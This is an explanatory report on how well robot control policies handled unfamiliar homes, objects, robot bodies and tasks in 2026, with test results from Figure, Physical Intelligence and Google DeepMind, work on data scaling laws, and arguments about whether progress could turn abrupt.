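A robot that could start work in any kitchen without preparation would avoid that cost. In 2026 several companies tested robot policies in homes, on robot bodies or at tasks absent from the training data, and the policies succeeded in 40 to 80% of attempts. The companies ran most of these tests themselves. On familiar tasks the best policies often succeed more than 90% of the time. Robots can do some work in unfamiliar conditions, but few customers could leave them unsupervised.

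### How engineers train a robot policy

Most of the robots in these tests run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in detail. The paper comes from Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that develops control policies and runs them on several kinds of robot.

Engineers begin with pretraining, in which a network learns from data that is easier to get than robot recordings. π0.7 builds on Gemma 3, a Google model that had already learned from images and text, so it could connect the word "mug" with pictures of mugs before it moved an arm. Other developers use recordings of people. For *Project Go-Big*, the humanoid maker Figure made a deal with the property company Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes, to help it gather video of people. *RDT2*, a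 model meant to control many different arms, uses over 10,000 hours of demonstrations that people recorded with a hand-held device instead of a robot.

The network then learns from teleoperated demonstrations, which record the camera images, the joint positions and the movements. For each moment in the recordings, training adjusts the network to make the operator's actual next movements more probable. In symbols, it maximizes the average of

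log π(a | o, C)

where π is the policy, a is the next stretch of movement, o is what the robot has recently sensed, and C is the instruction.

Copying operators is harder when they work in different ways. If one grips a shirt by the left sleeve and another by the right, a network that blends the two will reach for the middle of the shirt, which is no use. π0.7 produces each movement by starting from random numbers and refining them in five rounds, so different starting numbers can lead to different complete movements instead of a blend. The recordings are also labeled with how long the attempt took, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and where the robot made a mistake.

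π0.7 takes in up to four camera views, with a few earlier frames from each, and outputs the next 50 steps of movement, which last one second on most of the company's robots. By the time the robot has carried out the first 15 or 25 steps, the policy has calculated a new sequence from fresh images, so the robot can correct its course two or three times a second. A second network splits a long job such as cleaning a kitchen into short instructions such as "open the fridge door". An optional image generator draws what the scene should look like a few seconds later, and the policy uses that picture as a goal. *Helix*, the first version of Figure's model, was similarly divided into one network that interpreted the scene and a faster one that sent out movements 200 times a second.

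A robot that has only copied people does badly when it gets into a situation that none of the operators met. Engineers correct this by letting it practise. The robot attempts the task alone, people step in when it goes wrong, and the engineers then retrain the network to favour the movements that led to success. Physical Intelligence had already used this method to train specialist policies for making espresso, building cardboard boxes and folding laundry. The company added recordings of the specialists' attempts, including failures, to the training data for π0.7, a single general policy. For each job, the team prompts the robot for quality 5 and no mistakes. π0.7 performed about as well as the specialists on all of these jobs, and did worse on every one when trained without the practice recordings.

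### Four kinds of novelty

A policy can encounter new objects, places and tasks, and engineers can also move it to a new robot body. Joint commands learned on a lighter arm, for example, would put the gripper of a heavier arm with a longer reach in the wrong spot.

Tests often mix different kinds of novelty. An unfamiliar house usually contains unfamiliar towels, so testing a robot in a new place usually means testing it on new objects too. Success with one kind of novelty is also weak evidence of success with another, since a robot could fold towels in every house in a city and still be unable to fold a shirt.

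Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) called generalization the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility or dexterity, because every home is different. Results with new objects were poor at the time. NVIDIA tested its GR00T models on picking up and placing ten objects that were absent from their pretraining data. Without extra training, GR00T N1 never succeeded, and its successor, N1.5, succeeded 15% of the time.

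### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure tested how its humanoid robot handled new places and new objects together. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and ran the robot in them with a new policy, Helix 2.5. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced the results on X and linked to the company's write-up, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. *Helix 2.5, a humanoid model that did housework in 30 unfamiliar homes* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of that write-up, describes the rules of the test.

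Figure had used recordings from other places to train a separate version of the policy for each of three chores: tidying toys, folding towels and making a bed. It used these versions in all 30 homes without adjusting them. Figure obtained the toys, towels and bedding separately, and an AI model and human reviewers checked that none of them appeared in the chore recordings. The sofas, beds and tables were the homes' own. Before each trial, people scattered the toys, dropped the towels in a heap or unmade the bed.

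The robot attempted each chore 140 times and got no credit for a partly finished job. Figure also counted a trial as a failure if the robot ran out of time or a person had to step in for safety.

| Chore | What the robot had to do | Successes with pretraining on human behaviour | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Put two pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place and spread the duvet flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
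| Folding towels | Fold four towels and put them all in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying toys | Put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

The last column of the table shows the most informative part of the experiment, a second policy that Figure trained with the same design and the same chore recordings but without pretraining on Index, its collection of recorded human behaviour. Both policies faced the same kinds of starting mess and were scored the same way. The policy without pretraining succeeded 35 times and the other 237 times. That difference is far too large to be luck, so the robot must have learned something from the human recordings that it could use in unfamiliar houses. Figure's text gives the lower success rate as 9%, although 35 out of 420 is 8.3%.

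Index contained some examples of these chores. ifanr's *Figure Sends a Robot Empty-Handed into Strangers' Homes* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that no chore in the test made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data. But Index is very large, and according to Tencent Technology's *Figure Rented 30 Homes*, it grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, or some 50,000 hours a day. At that rate, 1.90% of one day's recordings would be nearly 1,000 hours.

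The low success rate for toys is partly due to the scoring, which requires the robot to get every toy right. If the robot handles 14 toys and each attempt is independent of the others, a 40% chance of getting them all right implies that it succeeds with each toy about 94% of the time. Without pretraining, the 5% rate implies about 81% per toy. Pretraining therefore cut failures per toy by about two-thirds, from 19% to 6%, and this raised the success rate for the whole chore eightfold. To tidy a room successfully 95% of the time, the robot would have to succeed with each toy about 99.6% of the time, so its failures per toy would have to fall by another factor of about 17. These figures are rough because real failures are not independent, since one awkward room can cause failures with several toys.

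The failures may be due more to the chores themselves than to unfamiliar surroundings. Figure's previous policy, Helix 02, had to learn from recordings made in the place where it would work. Yet according to ifanr, Helix 2.5 matched the success rate that Helix 02 had reached at a single site, with half as many chore recordings. The two policies differ in other ways, however, and Helix 2.5 might have done better still with recordings from each home.

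Figure's robot is also slow at some jobs. Zhidongxi's *Figure's New Model Is Here* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, timed the robot in the company's video at about a minute and a half to tidy a room and more than five minutes to fold four towels. The rules allowed three minutes for each towel.

### Does 56% count as generalization?

Rivals criticized the results within days, according to GeekPark's *Figure AI Claims to Have Found a Scaling Law for Robots* (2026). Tony Zhao, who runs Sunday Robotics, argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization, and pointed to the 183 failures, 84 of them at tidying toys. A home robot works around fragile objects, children and pets, so an owner cannot leave it alone if it fails almost half the time.

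Sunday Robotics, which competes with Figure to sell home robots, reports that its policy folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. GeekPark warns against a direct comparison, because one of Sunday's trials was a single garment while one of Figure's was four towels and a basket. Adjusting for this narrows the gap, but a robot that succeeds on 99.1% of single garments would still fold four in a row 96% of the time, compared with Figure's 62%. Figure's robot also had to fold in 30 homes it had never entered.

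Nikolai Ensslen, who formerly ran the motion-control company Synapticon and is now developing humanoid robots, welcomed the publication of success rates but said they proved that imitation learning, which copies recorded movements, does not generalize. Ensslen believes a system generalizes only if it works every time in a new place.

Under that definition no robot generalizes, and neither do Waymo's cars, which still ask remote staff for help. Researchers usually ask how much of a robot's ability carries over to things absent from its training data, and the comparison between 8% and 56% is good evidence that some did. Ensslen also predicts that copying will never be enough, while Figure expects more data to raise the success rate, based on a scaling law, a regular relation between the amount of data and the robot's errors. One test at one dataset size cannot show which prediction is right.

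The test homes may also have been easier to work in than real ones. The robot succeeded at least once in all 30, but GeekPark's reporter thought they still looked like well-lit show homes. The rooms weren't filled with anyone's belongings, and there was no toddler taking toys back out of the basket.

### A robot body that had never folded a shirt

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 results, published in April 2026, include a cleaner test of a new robot body. Most of the company's recordings of laundry folding came from a pair of light arms fixed to a table. The team ran the same policy on two UR5e arms, which are heavier industrial machines with a longer reach. The company had recorded no laundry folding on those arms.

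To find out how hard this was, Ai and colleagues asked ten of their most experienced operators to fold shirts by steering the UR5e arms. The operators had spent an average of 375 hours controlling robots, but none had folded a shirt with these arms, and they got no practice. Each made three attempts under the same time limit as the robot.

| | Operators steering the robot | π0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful folds | 80.6% | 80% |
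| Average progress through the task | 90.9% | 85.6% |

The people in the comparison were using the machine for the first time, and any of them could have folded the shirt by hand in seconds. Their thirty attempts leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, and the paper does not report how many attempts the robot made. Each shirt started flat on the table, so the robot did not have to untangle it.

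The way the robot gripped the cloth is perhaps stronger evidence than the score, because the policy had adapted its method to the new arms. On the light arms, operators had often tilted the gripper to press the fabric against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, the policy came straight down from above, which suits the position of the larger arms. The policy also adapted in another experiment, for which the team had recorded people putting shirts into a bag with two arms, one of them holding the bag open. A taller single arm running π0.7 dropped the shirts in from above.

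If this holds up, companies could collect recordings on cheap arms that are easy to steer, then use the policy on industrial arms that are expensive and awkward to teach. A maker with several robot models would not need to start again for each one.

### New tasks, with and without a coach

Physical Intelligence also tested π0.7 on tasks for which it had deliberately collected no robot recordings. When simply asked, the model could do several short ones, such as pressing down a French press plunger, scooping rice into a cooker or wiping headphones.

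The robot could not complete longer tasks from a single request. One such task was cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, which has several stages and can take up to five minutes. The robot could do it when a coach gave one instruction at a time, such as "open the air fryer" and then "pick up the sweet potato". Two earlier versions of the model made very little progress even with coaching, because they could not follow the instructions well enough.

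The team then used the coach's instructions to train the network that splits long jobs into steps. The robot could then instruct itself, and on five new tasks it did roughly as well alone as with a live coach. Nobody had to steer the arms through any of these tasks. Talking a robot through a job is much easier than operating it remotely, and most customers could do it. But coaching can only combine steps that the robot can already perform, so it would not teach the robot a new movement.

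Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60 to 80% for new tasks and for familiar tasks on a robot that had never done them. For other familiar tasks, the rate often exceeded 90%. They say they cannot be sure which tasks were new, because similar kitchen appliances had appeared in videos of people and in other laboratories' recordings, and the training data are so large that they may include a related movement under a different name. They think this matters little, because a robot that can recombine old skills on request is useful whether or not each piece is new.

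Variety in the training data seems to help robots do tasks they were not trained for. When the team removed the fifth of its robot recordings that covered the widest range of tasks, performance on new short tasks fell substantially. Removing a random fifth lowered it much less.

The company also tested the robot on 14 jobs in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. Each job had three to six instructions, such as tidying things away or wiping up a spill. π0.7 followed more of the instructions than its two predecessors did. With only six rooms, this is a much smaller test of new places than Figure's.

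### Car parts at Mercedes-Benz

In November, Google DeepMind announced *Gemini Robotics 2.5* and reported that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. DeepMind called the trial a proof of concept.

A 96% success rate at one job for one customer is evidence of reliability, but does not by itself show that the robot can generalize. The rate may also be too low for a factory. If it applies to each part and the robot handled one every 30 seconds, the robot would make about five mistakes an hour, and someone would have to be nearby to correct each one.

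Success rates for Google DeepMind's previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, varied widely from task to task, so a demonstration of one task can mislead about the others. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports the company's own figures. A humanoid with that model picked things up from a shelf 76.3% of the time, from a table 68.4% and from the floor 45.7%. With a more dexterous pair of hands, it unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in only 36% of the time, perhaps because the thread has to line up first. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts. The model can adapt to a different robot within a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, so moving to a new body still takes some extra work.

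### Language models at the controls

The kind of general-purpose language model that answers questions and writes software can also operate a robot. It processes camera images, selects an action, sends a command, then checks new images for the result. GeekPark reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 has changed what some robotics engineers mean by generalization, because it can try an unfamiliar task, detect that the attempt failed and adjust. A policy trained only to copy movements may repeat a movement that failed.

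How well a language model can operate a robot depends heavily on what it controls. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies risks from advanced models, found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly. They could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained, or had simple tools for working out which way the robot was facing. The team concluded that the leading models could not yet control a humanoid without a pre-trained controller, though newer models were improving quickly.

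In an outside test in November 2026, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models ten tasks to do with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, which is consistent with a true rate between about 51% and 71%. The test shows that a model built mainly for text and computer work can get a humanoid to do something useful. The Anthropic results are a reason for caution about reading more into the score, because much of the skill may lie in the controller underneath the model. Simulated objects also behave more predictably than real ones, such as towels.

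Speed is another obstacle. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology website, notes that these models take long pauses between commands because they reason slowly and often work over an internet connection. π0.7, by contrast, corrects its movements every third or half of a second. A robot that waited several seconds for each instruction could sort laundry but not catch a slipping cup.

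Robots will therefore most likely use a language model to plan and a trained policy to move. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, expects off-the-shelf models to handle the reasoning in robot work, such as deciding where objects belong and keeping track of a long job. If so, robots will get better at unfamiliar tasks partly because ordinary language models are improving quickly, and robot companies do not have to pay for those improvements.

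### Who ran the tests

| Test | What was new | Success rate | Speed | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 2.5, three household chores | Place and objects | 56% (237 of 420) | 1.5 minutes to tidy a room, over 5 minutes for four towels | Figure |
| π0.7, folding shirts | Robot body, for this task | 80% | Within the time limit set for human operators | Physical Intelligence |
| π0.7, short and coached tasks | Task | 60–80% | Up to 5 minutes for a cooking task | Physical Intelligence |
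| Gemini Robotics 2.5, packing car parts | One job at one customer's plant | 96% | – | Google DeepMind |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, simulated humanoid | General language model in place of a robot policy | 61% (61 of 100) | – | Artificial Analysis |

The rates can't be used to rank the policies, because folding one flat shirt is much easier than finding 14 toys around a house. All the tests on real robots came from the company that made the policy. Such a company chooses the tasks, the rooms and the definition of success, and decides whether to publish. Figure reduced this problem by publishing the number of trials, the rules and a weak baseline. ifanr adds that the scoring was blind. Adcock also posted four hours of video, but it can show only some of the 420 trials, because fitting them all would require an average of 34 seconds each.

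Outsiders sometimes set tasks for robotics companies to attempt. The roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of household challenges that seemed beyond the robots of the time, such as putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter. Robots met many of them within months. Holson told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that the list had "wildly underestimated what’s possible" with cameras and simple grippers. But the robots had not generalized to these tasks. Holson explains that companies train a robot on hundreds of demonstrations of the task, so the results show how quickly companies can now teach a robot a chosen task. Physical Intelligence later used π0.7 to make a peanut butter sandwich, turn a shirt inside out and drive through a self-closing door without extra training for each task, although all three were in its training data.

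RoboArena, which Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues set up in 2025, is closer to an independent test. Staff at seven universities run competing policies on the same model of robot arm. They choose their own tasks, objects and rooms, so developers cannot prepare for them. For each task they run two policies without knowing which is which, then record which one did better. The organizers combine hundreds of these comparisons into a ranking. Karl Pertsch also co-wrote the π0.7 paper, but the blind comparisons leave little room for favouritism.

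The method measures which policy is better, but a care home or a warehouse needs to know how often a robot fails. It also covers only policies that developers let outsiders run, and it tests them on a single arm fixed in place. Helix 2.5 controls a walking humanoid made by Figure, so no university can enter it in these comparisons. Nobody outside the company has repeated the test in the 30 homes.

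## Does robot performance improve smoothly as data grows?

Figure and Ensslen disagree about how much robots can improve with more recordings. Several teams have measured how performance changes with the amount of data. Averaged over many tasks, it has risen fairly steadily each time the data multiplied, but individual tasks have sometimes gone from never working to usually working in one step.

### What a scaling law predicts

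A scaling law can link performance to the amount of data, the size of the model or the computation used to train it. Recent robot studies often report one for data, in this form:

S = a + b × log₁₀(N)

Here S is the success rate in per cent, N is the hours of training data, and b is the number of percentage points gained with each tenfold increase in data. Suppose a policy trained on 1,000 hours succeeds 40% of the time and b is 20. Then 10,000 hours gives 60% and 100,000 hours gives 80%. The gain from 40% to 60% takes 9,000 extra hours, and the gain from 60% to 80% takes 90,000. Each additional point takes about 12% more data, which is 120 hours at the start of this example and 12,000 hours at the end.

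A law like this makes forecasting possible. A company can train small policies on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 hours of data, draw a line through the results, and estimate how well a policy trained on 16,000 hours would perform before paying for that data. If its data grows tenfold every year, its success rate rises by a steady, predictable 20 points a year.

However, many studies plot validation loss, the policy's average error in predicting the next movement in recordings held back from training. This error can shrink smoothly while the robot's usefulness changes fast. Suppose a job takes 30 movements, any mistake ruins the result, and each tenfold increase in data halves the chance of a mistake on each movement. As that chance falls from 16% to 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%, the robot's success rate on the whole job rises from 0.5% to 8%, 29%, 55% and 74%. A customer who needs a 50% success rate would have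 no reason to buy the robot until the data had grown a thousandfold.

Researchers disagree about how well validation loss predicts success. *EgoScale* (2026) reports a strong correlation between the two on real robots. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Curse of Precision* that prediction error did not always track success, and they measured success directly instead.

### More places and objects

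Lin and colleagues (2024) recorded over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots for *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, the best-known early study. They varied the number of places, objects and demonstrations of each. Performance in new places with new objects roughly followed a power law, so each doubling of the number of places or objects cut the remaining shortfall by about the same proportion. Extra demonstrations in the same place with the same object soon stopped helping. Four people then spent an afternoon recording two new tasks in many different places, and policies trained on those recordings succeeded about 90% of the time in new places.

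Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Choose What to Manipulate*, doubt that the power law extends far. They trained 76 policies on between one and 16 kinds of object and tested each on 16 unfamiliar objects, with 30 trials per object. The scorers did not know which policy they were watching. Performance rose each time the number of training objects doubled, but the gains shrank. On both tasks, curves that level off towards a ceiling fitted better than a power law. However, each curve has only five points, so its shape is uncertain, and on one task the power law fitted almost as well. Both studies covered single tasks, so their results show how to teach a robot to do one job in many places, which is far short of a general-purpose robot.

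### More hours of robot data

Zhao, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning*, tested a single policy on several tasks. They pretrained the same network on 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,000 hours of recordings from six collections of robot data, holding computation fixed. Each set contained the smaller ones. After further training on the test tasks, real robots folded clothes, sorted waste, moved a USB plug between ports, made iced tea and dropped rings onto a rotating platform. The tests used objects, backgrounds or platform speeds that did not appear in the demonstrations.

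Average success under these changed conditions rose from 8% to 37%, gaining about 25 percentage points for each tenfold increase in data. A straight line against the logarithm of the data accounted for 97% of the variation between the five results (R² = 0.970).

The amount of data the robots would need to become reliable depends almost entirely on the formula used to extrapolate. On the straight line, 95% success would take about 600,000 hours. A power law in which the failure rate shrinks by 28% with each tenfold increase in data also passes through 8% and 37%, and the two curves are less than two percentage points apart between 200 and 3,000 hours. But the power law does not reach 95% until about 170 billion hours. The straight line must become too optimistic at some point, since it would eventually pass 100%, and five measurements below 40% are not enough to determine where performance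 would fall below it.

### When more data does not help

Scaling laws can also fail to appear until engineers remove some obstacle. Alibaba's Qwen team found one such obstacle in how robots record their movements. For the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), the team assembled about 38,100 hours of training data from open collections covering many kinds of robot. The same joint angle may lift one robot's arm and swing another's sideways, so a network trained on the raw numbers receives conflicting examples.

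The team gave each kind of measurement a fixed position in the list of numbers that describes a robot, and expressed the gripper's movements relative to the camera. Movements that look alike in the picture then have similar numbers, whichever arm made them. To test this approach, called alignment, the team trained policies on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the data and measured their errors on 154 tasks absent from all the training sets. With alignment, the error fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of data. Without it, the error on gripper movements was much higher and changed erratically as data grew.

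Alignment also made a large difference on a real robot. The team trained a policy on many recordings from one two-armed robot and a few from another, then tested the second robot on four tasks for which it had no recordings. It succeeded in 55% of attempts, compared with 7.5% without the shared layout and 12.5% when only the camera-based movements were missing.

The team's simulated tests also show that a benchmark can easily hide the value of data. None of the versions clearly improved with more pretraining on the standard test scenes, which resembled the training scenes. But when the team changed the lighting, background, clutter and table height together, the aligned policy improved steadily as the data grew.

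Xu and colleagues trained a simulated arm to roll a ball to a target. With a small network, performance did not improve regularly as they added demonstrations, but an almost identical experiment with a larger network produced a near-perfect scaling law. A flat curve may therefore mean that a method has reached its limit or that engineers have made a fixable mistake, and outsiders usually cannot tell which.

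### Video of people

Robot recordings are scarce, so developers increasingly pretrain on video that people film from head height while they work. *EgoScale* used 20,854 hours and found that validation loss fell almost perfectly linearly with the logarithm of the data. *λ0* (2026) reports a similar line for humanoid robots that walk and handle objects. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) measured success directly, keeping the robot data and the number of training steps fixed while raising the human video from zero to 7,831 hours in four equal increments. On four real tasks with 20 trials each, success improved with every increase.

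The largest test comes from Dyna Robotics, a company that trained a model on over a million hours of such video, which it equates to 170 years of a person's waking life. According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, a newsletter article, the company trained the same model on four amounts of video, added some robot data, and tested it on 14 tasks:

| Hours of human video | Average score on 14 tasks | Turning a key in a lockbox |
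|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 0% |
| 1 million | 53% | 90% |

The average rose by 11 points per tenfold increase in data, without a sudden jump. The key-turning task stayed at zero through a hundredfold increase and then jumped to 90%. If that task is one of the 14 and counts equally, it accounts for more than six of the eight points the average gained in the last step, and the other 13 tasks improved by only about two points on average. Extrapolating the key task's own results would have led to a prediction of failure at a million hours. Extrapolating the average would have given a roughly correct forecast of the average, but no indication of which task was about to start working.

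Dyna says it is aiming for 10 million hours. At the same pace, that would bring the average to about 64%.

*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, reports a different kind of threshold. The researchers tracked people's hands in three dimensions and trained the policy on the hand movements as if they were gripper movements. They then tested robots in settings that appeared only in the human video. The video hardly helped when the policy had little pretraining on robot data. After pretraining on a wide variety of robot data, adding the video nearly doubled performance.

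Physical Intelligence explains this by the patterns of activity inside the network. With no pretraining, pictures of a human hand and pictures of a gripper produce quite separate patterns, so what the network learns from one does not carry over to the other. The patterns increasingly overlap as the pretraining becomes more varied. This change is gradual, but it can make a nearly useless source of data valuable, an effect that a forecast based only on the growth of robot recordings would miss.

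Figure's claimed scaling law also concerns transfer from people to robots, and its early evidence came from walking. In 2025, Figure reported that robots trained only on human video could find their way through cluttered rooms. The 30-home test is stronger evidence, but it compared only all of the video with none of it, so it can't show whether performance improves smoothly as data grows.

### Fine tolerances

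Xu and colleagues asked how much more data a robot needs when a job leaves less room for error. They used a simulated arm that had to put a square peg into a square hole, and varied the gap between them from 10 millimetres down to 4. They trained over 100 policies on this and two other tasks, each on a different number of demonstrations or a different tolerance. The number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate fitted this formula:

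log₂(N) = m / (P − c) + n

N is the number of demonstrations, P is the gap in millimetres, and m and n are constants fitted to the results. The important term is c, the finest tolerance that the system could reach with unlimited data. For the peg it was 2.35 millimetres. As P approaches c, the fraction grows without limit, and N grows faster than exponentially. For a 90% success rate, the fitted values give:

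| Gap between peg and hole | Demonstrations needed for 90% success |
|---|---|
| 10 mm | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 300,000 |
| 4 mm | 28 million |

The training sets mostly held a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, so the last two rows are extrapolations. The whole study also took place in simulation. Within the measured range, though, halving the failure rate clearly took a larger increase in data as the gap narrowed, from about 2.6 times as much at 10 millimetres to 7 times at 5 millimetres and 38 times at 4 millimetres.

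Better equipment and better teaching were easier ways to improve precision than adding data. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised c from 2.35 to 3.85 millimetres, while changing the teacher lowered it to 1.27. The original teacher was a program that lined up the peg with small corrections at the mouth of the hole, and it succeeded about 98% of the time with a 5-millimetre gap. The replacement pushed the peg straight in and failed about half the time, but the researchers kept only its successes. Its movements were easier to copy because the same camera image was always paired with the same action.

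Many parts in real assembly fit together with a gap of a fraction of a millimetre, smaller than the study's best limit of 1.00 millimetre. If the pattern holds on real hardware, more demonstrations will not be enough for such work. Engineers would have to add cameras, touch sensors or conventional control methods, which achieve high precision by calculation and need no demonstrations. Results on real robots are consistent with this. In one set of tests, Qwen's policy put the right object in a basket in all ten attempts, despite unfamiliar objects and a cluttered background. It inserted a disc into a slot in only two of five attempts, and on another robot, after 20 demonstrations, it never inserted a screw.

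A general policy may therefore become useful for laundry, tidying and loading boxes well before it can assemble a gearbox. Industrial robots spread in the opposite order, starting with precise, repetitive factory work.

### The 100,000-year data gap

In 2025 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Science Robotics* that robots were 100,000 years of data behind language models. The figure is the time a person would need to read a large language model's training text. That text contains 15 trillion word fragments, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would read 126 million words a year and finish in about 90,000 years.

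Counted the same way, in years of nonstop recording, the robot collections are tiny:

| Collection | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Robot recordings in Qwen's training data | 11,420 | 1.3 |
| Robot data that Qwen's team made from human video | 24,808 | 2.8 |
| *EgoScale*'s human video | 20,854 | 2.4 |
| Dyna's human video | Over 1 million | 114 |
| Goldberg's estimate for language models | 876 million | 100,000 |

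Years of data are only a rough basis for comparing robots with language models, because a year of reading and a year of folding towels contain different amounts of information. Goldberg thinks robots may need more data than language models because physical work is more complex, but they might need less because policies such as π0.7 start with what their underlying models learned from text and images. The two extrapolations from Zhao and colleagues' results are also inconclusive. Reaching 95% success would take about 70 years of data if the trend is a straight line and 19 million years if it is a power law, and Goldberg's figure lies in between.

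Teleoperation cannot close the gap by itself, because each hour of recording takes at least an hour of a person's time and a robot's. Recording 876 million hours in ten years would occupy about 44,000 full-time operators. Many recordings are also faulty. When Qwen's team checked whether the commands in one subset of a public collection matched the robot's actual movements, 81% of the episodes failed. For a narrow job, a small amount of good data can be enough. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* reports that eight hours of carefully chosen demonstrations were enough to teach a robot one package-handling job. The first version of Figure's general policy used roughly 500 hours, according to The Rundown AI's *Figure bets on up to 100,000 GPUs to scale its humanoid AI*.

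Human video grows much faster. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that people had uploaded 16 million videos, for which Figure had paid them $15 million, or less than a dollar each. They were adding 4.9 years of footage a day. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of video would take about 56 years. Figure also says it is on a path to 100 times as much and will spend over $1 billion on data and computing within a year. At 100 times the rate, the same collection would take about seven months.

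But a video of a person does not record how hard the hand pressed or what a robot's joints should have done. Qwen's team used software to fill in part of this. It estimated the position of each hand, erased the arm and drew in a robot arm whose gripper followed the thumb and fingertips. The team also slowed the footage, because people move up to four times as fast as teleoperated robots. Repeating this for 15 kinds of robot turned 1,933 hours of video into 24,808 hours of robot data, about two-thirds of the whole collection, but added no new human behaviour. In the hardest simulated test, adding the converted data raised success from 54.7% to 58.7%, while adding the raw video raised it only to 55.0%.

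Simulation can produce data as fast as computers can run it, and it already supplies over 3,600 hours of the robot recordings in Qwen's collection. It has worked well for teaching robots to walk and balance. It is less reliable for handling objects, because small errors in how a simulator models friction, cloth or contact can cause a grasp that works in simulation to fail in the real world.

Robots at work could eventually produce more data than any of these sources. Ten thousand robots that each worked 16 hours a day would record 58 million hours a year and reach Goldberg's figure in 15 years, and a hundred thousand would reach it in 18 months. Goldberg recommends using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, then learning from what they record. The recordings would mostly show jobs that the robots could already do, in places that had already bought them, so they would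 add less variety than one might expect from so many hours. Collecting data at this scale also has to wait until robots are good enough for customers to want thousands of them.

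## Why might progress turn abrupt once robot policies generalize?

Some people expect robots to spread much faster than earlier machines once their policies generalize, for five main reasons. Small gains in reliability can make long jobs possible. A company can copy one good policy to every robot it has sold. Robots at work collect data that improves other robots. Advances in AI for office work carry over to robots. One policy can replace the separate engineering that each task now needs.

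AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments for expecting a jump in AI, including general versions of several of these. It found none of them convincing but called the question open. The review focused mainly on software, so its replies need some adjustment for robots.

### Small gains in reliability

Suppose clearing a kitchen takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins the result. If a robot completes each step 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it finishes the job about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 95% of the time. Hardly anyone would pay for the first robot, but many people might pay for the second. So if useful jobs take many steps, customers want them finished nearly every time, and policies improve steadily at single steps, robots will become useful much more suddenly than their skills improve.

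Going from 99% to 99.9% reliability still means eliminating nine errors out of ten, which could take years. The difference matters commercially because, as Rachman and colleagues point out, a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day at 99% reliability makes 100 mistakes a day.

The calculation also assumes that the robot never notices a mistake. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, work out what happens if software judges each attempt and orders another when it sees a failure:

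r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α

p\* = pα × (1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r)

Here p is the chance that one attempt at a step works, α is the chance that the software judges the attempt correctly, and k is the number of attempts allowed. The chance of a further attempt is r, and p\* is the chance that the step really ends in success. With up to five attempts per step, the formula gives these success rates for a 50-step job:

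| Success per attempt | No retries | Judge right 95% of the time | Judge right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.03% | 62% | 91% |
| 95% | 8% | 87% | 97% |
| 99% | 61% | 97% | 99.5% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

Retries make long jobs possible much earlier, and they make the job's success rate climb less steeply. As the success rate per attempt rises from 95% to 99.9%, the job's success rate rises from 87% to 99.7% with retries, compared with 8% to 95% without them. But retries also make the judge's accuracy matter a great deal. For a robot that succeeds on 85% of attempts, a judge that is right 99% of the time instead of 95% raises the job's success rate by 29 percentage points. Judging whether a cup is upright is largely a matter of interpreting pictures, so a better general AI model could produce that gain without any improvement in the robot's movements.

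The formula assumes that a failed attempt does no harm, but a robot that breaks a glass cannot retry with it. If one error in ten is irreversible, a robot with 99% success per step can finish at most about 95% of 50-step jobs, however good its judge is. Steps also depend on one another. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that reliable short behaviours often fail when engineers chain them. For example, a robot might successfully put a pan on the hob but leave its handle against the wall, and then be unable to pick it up.

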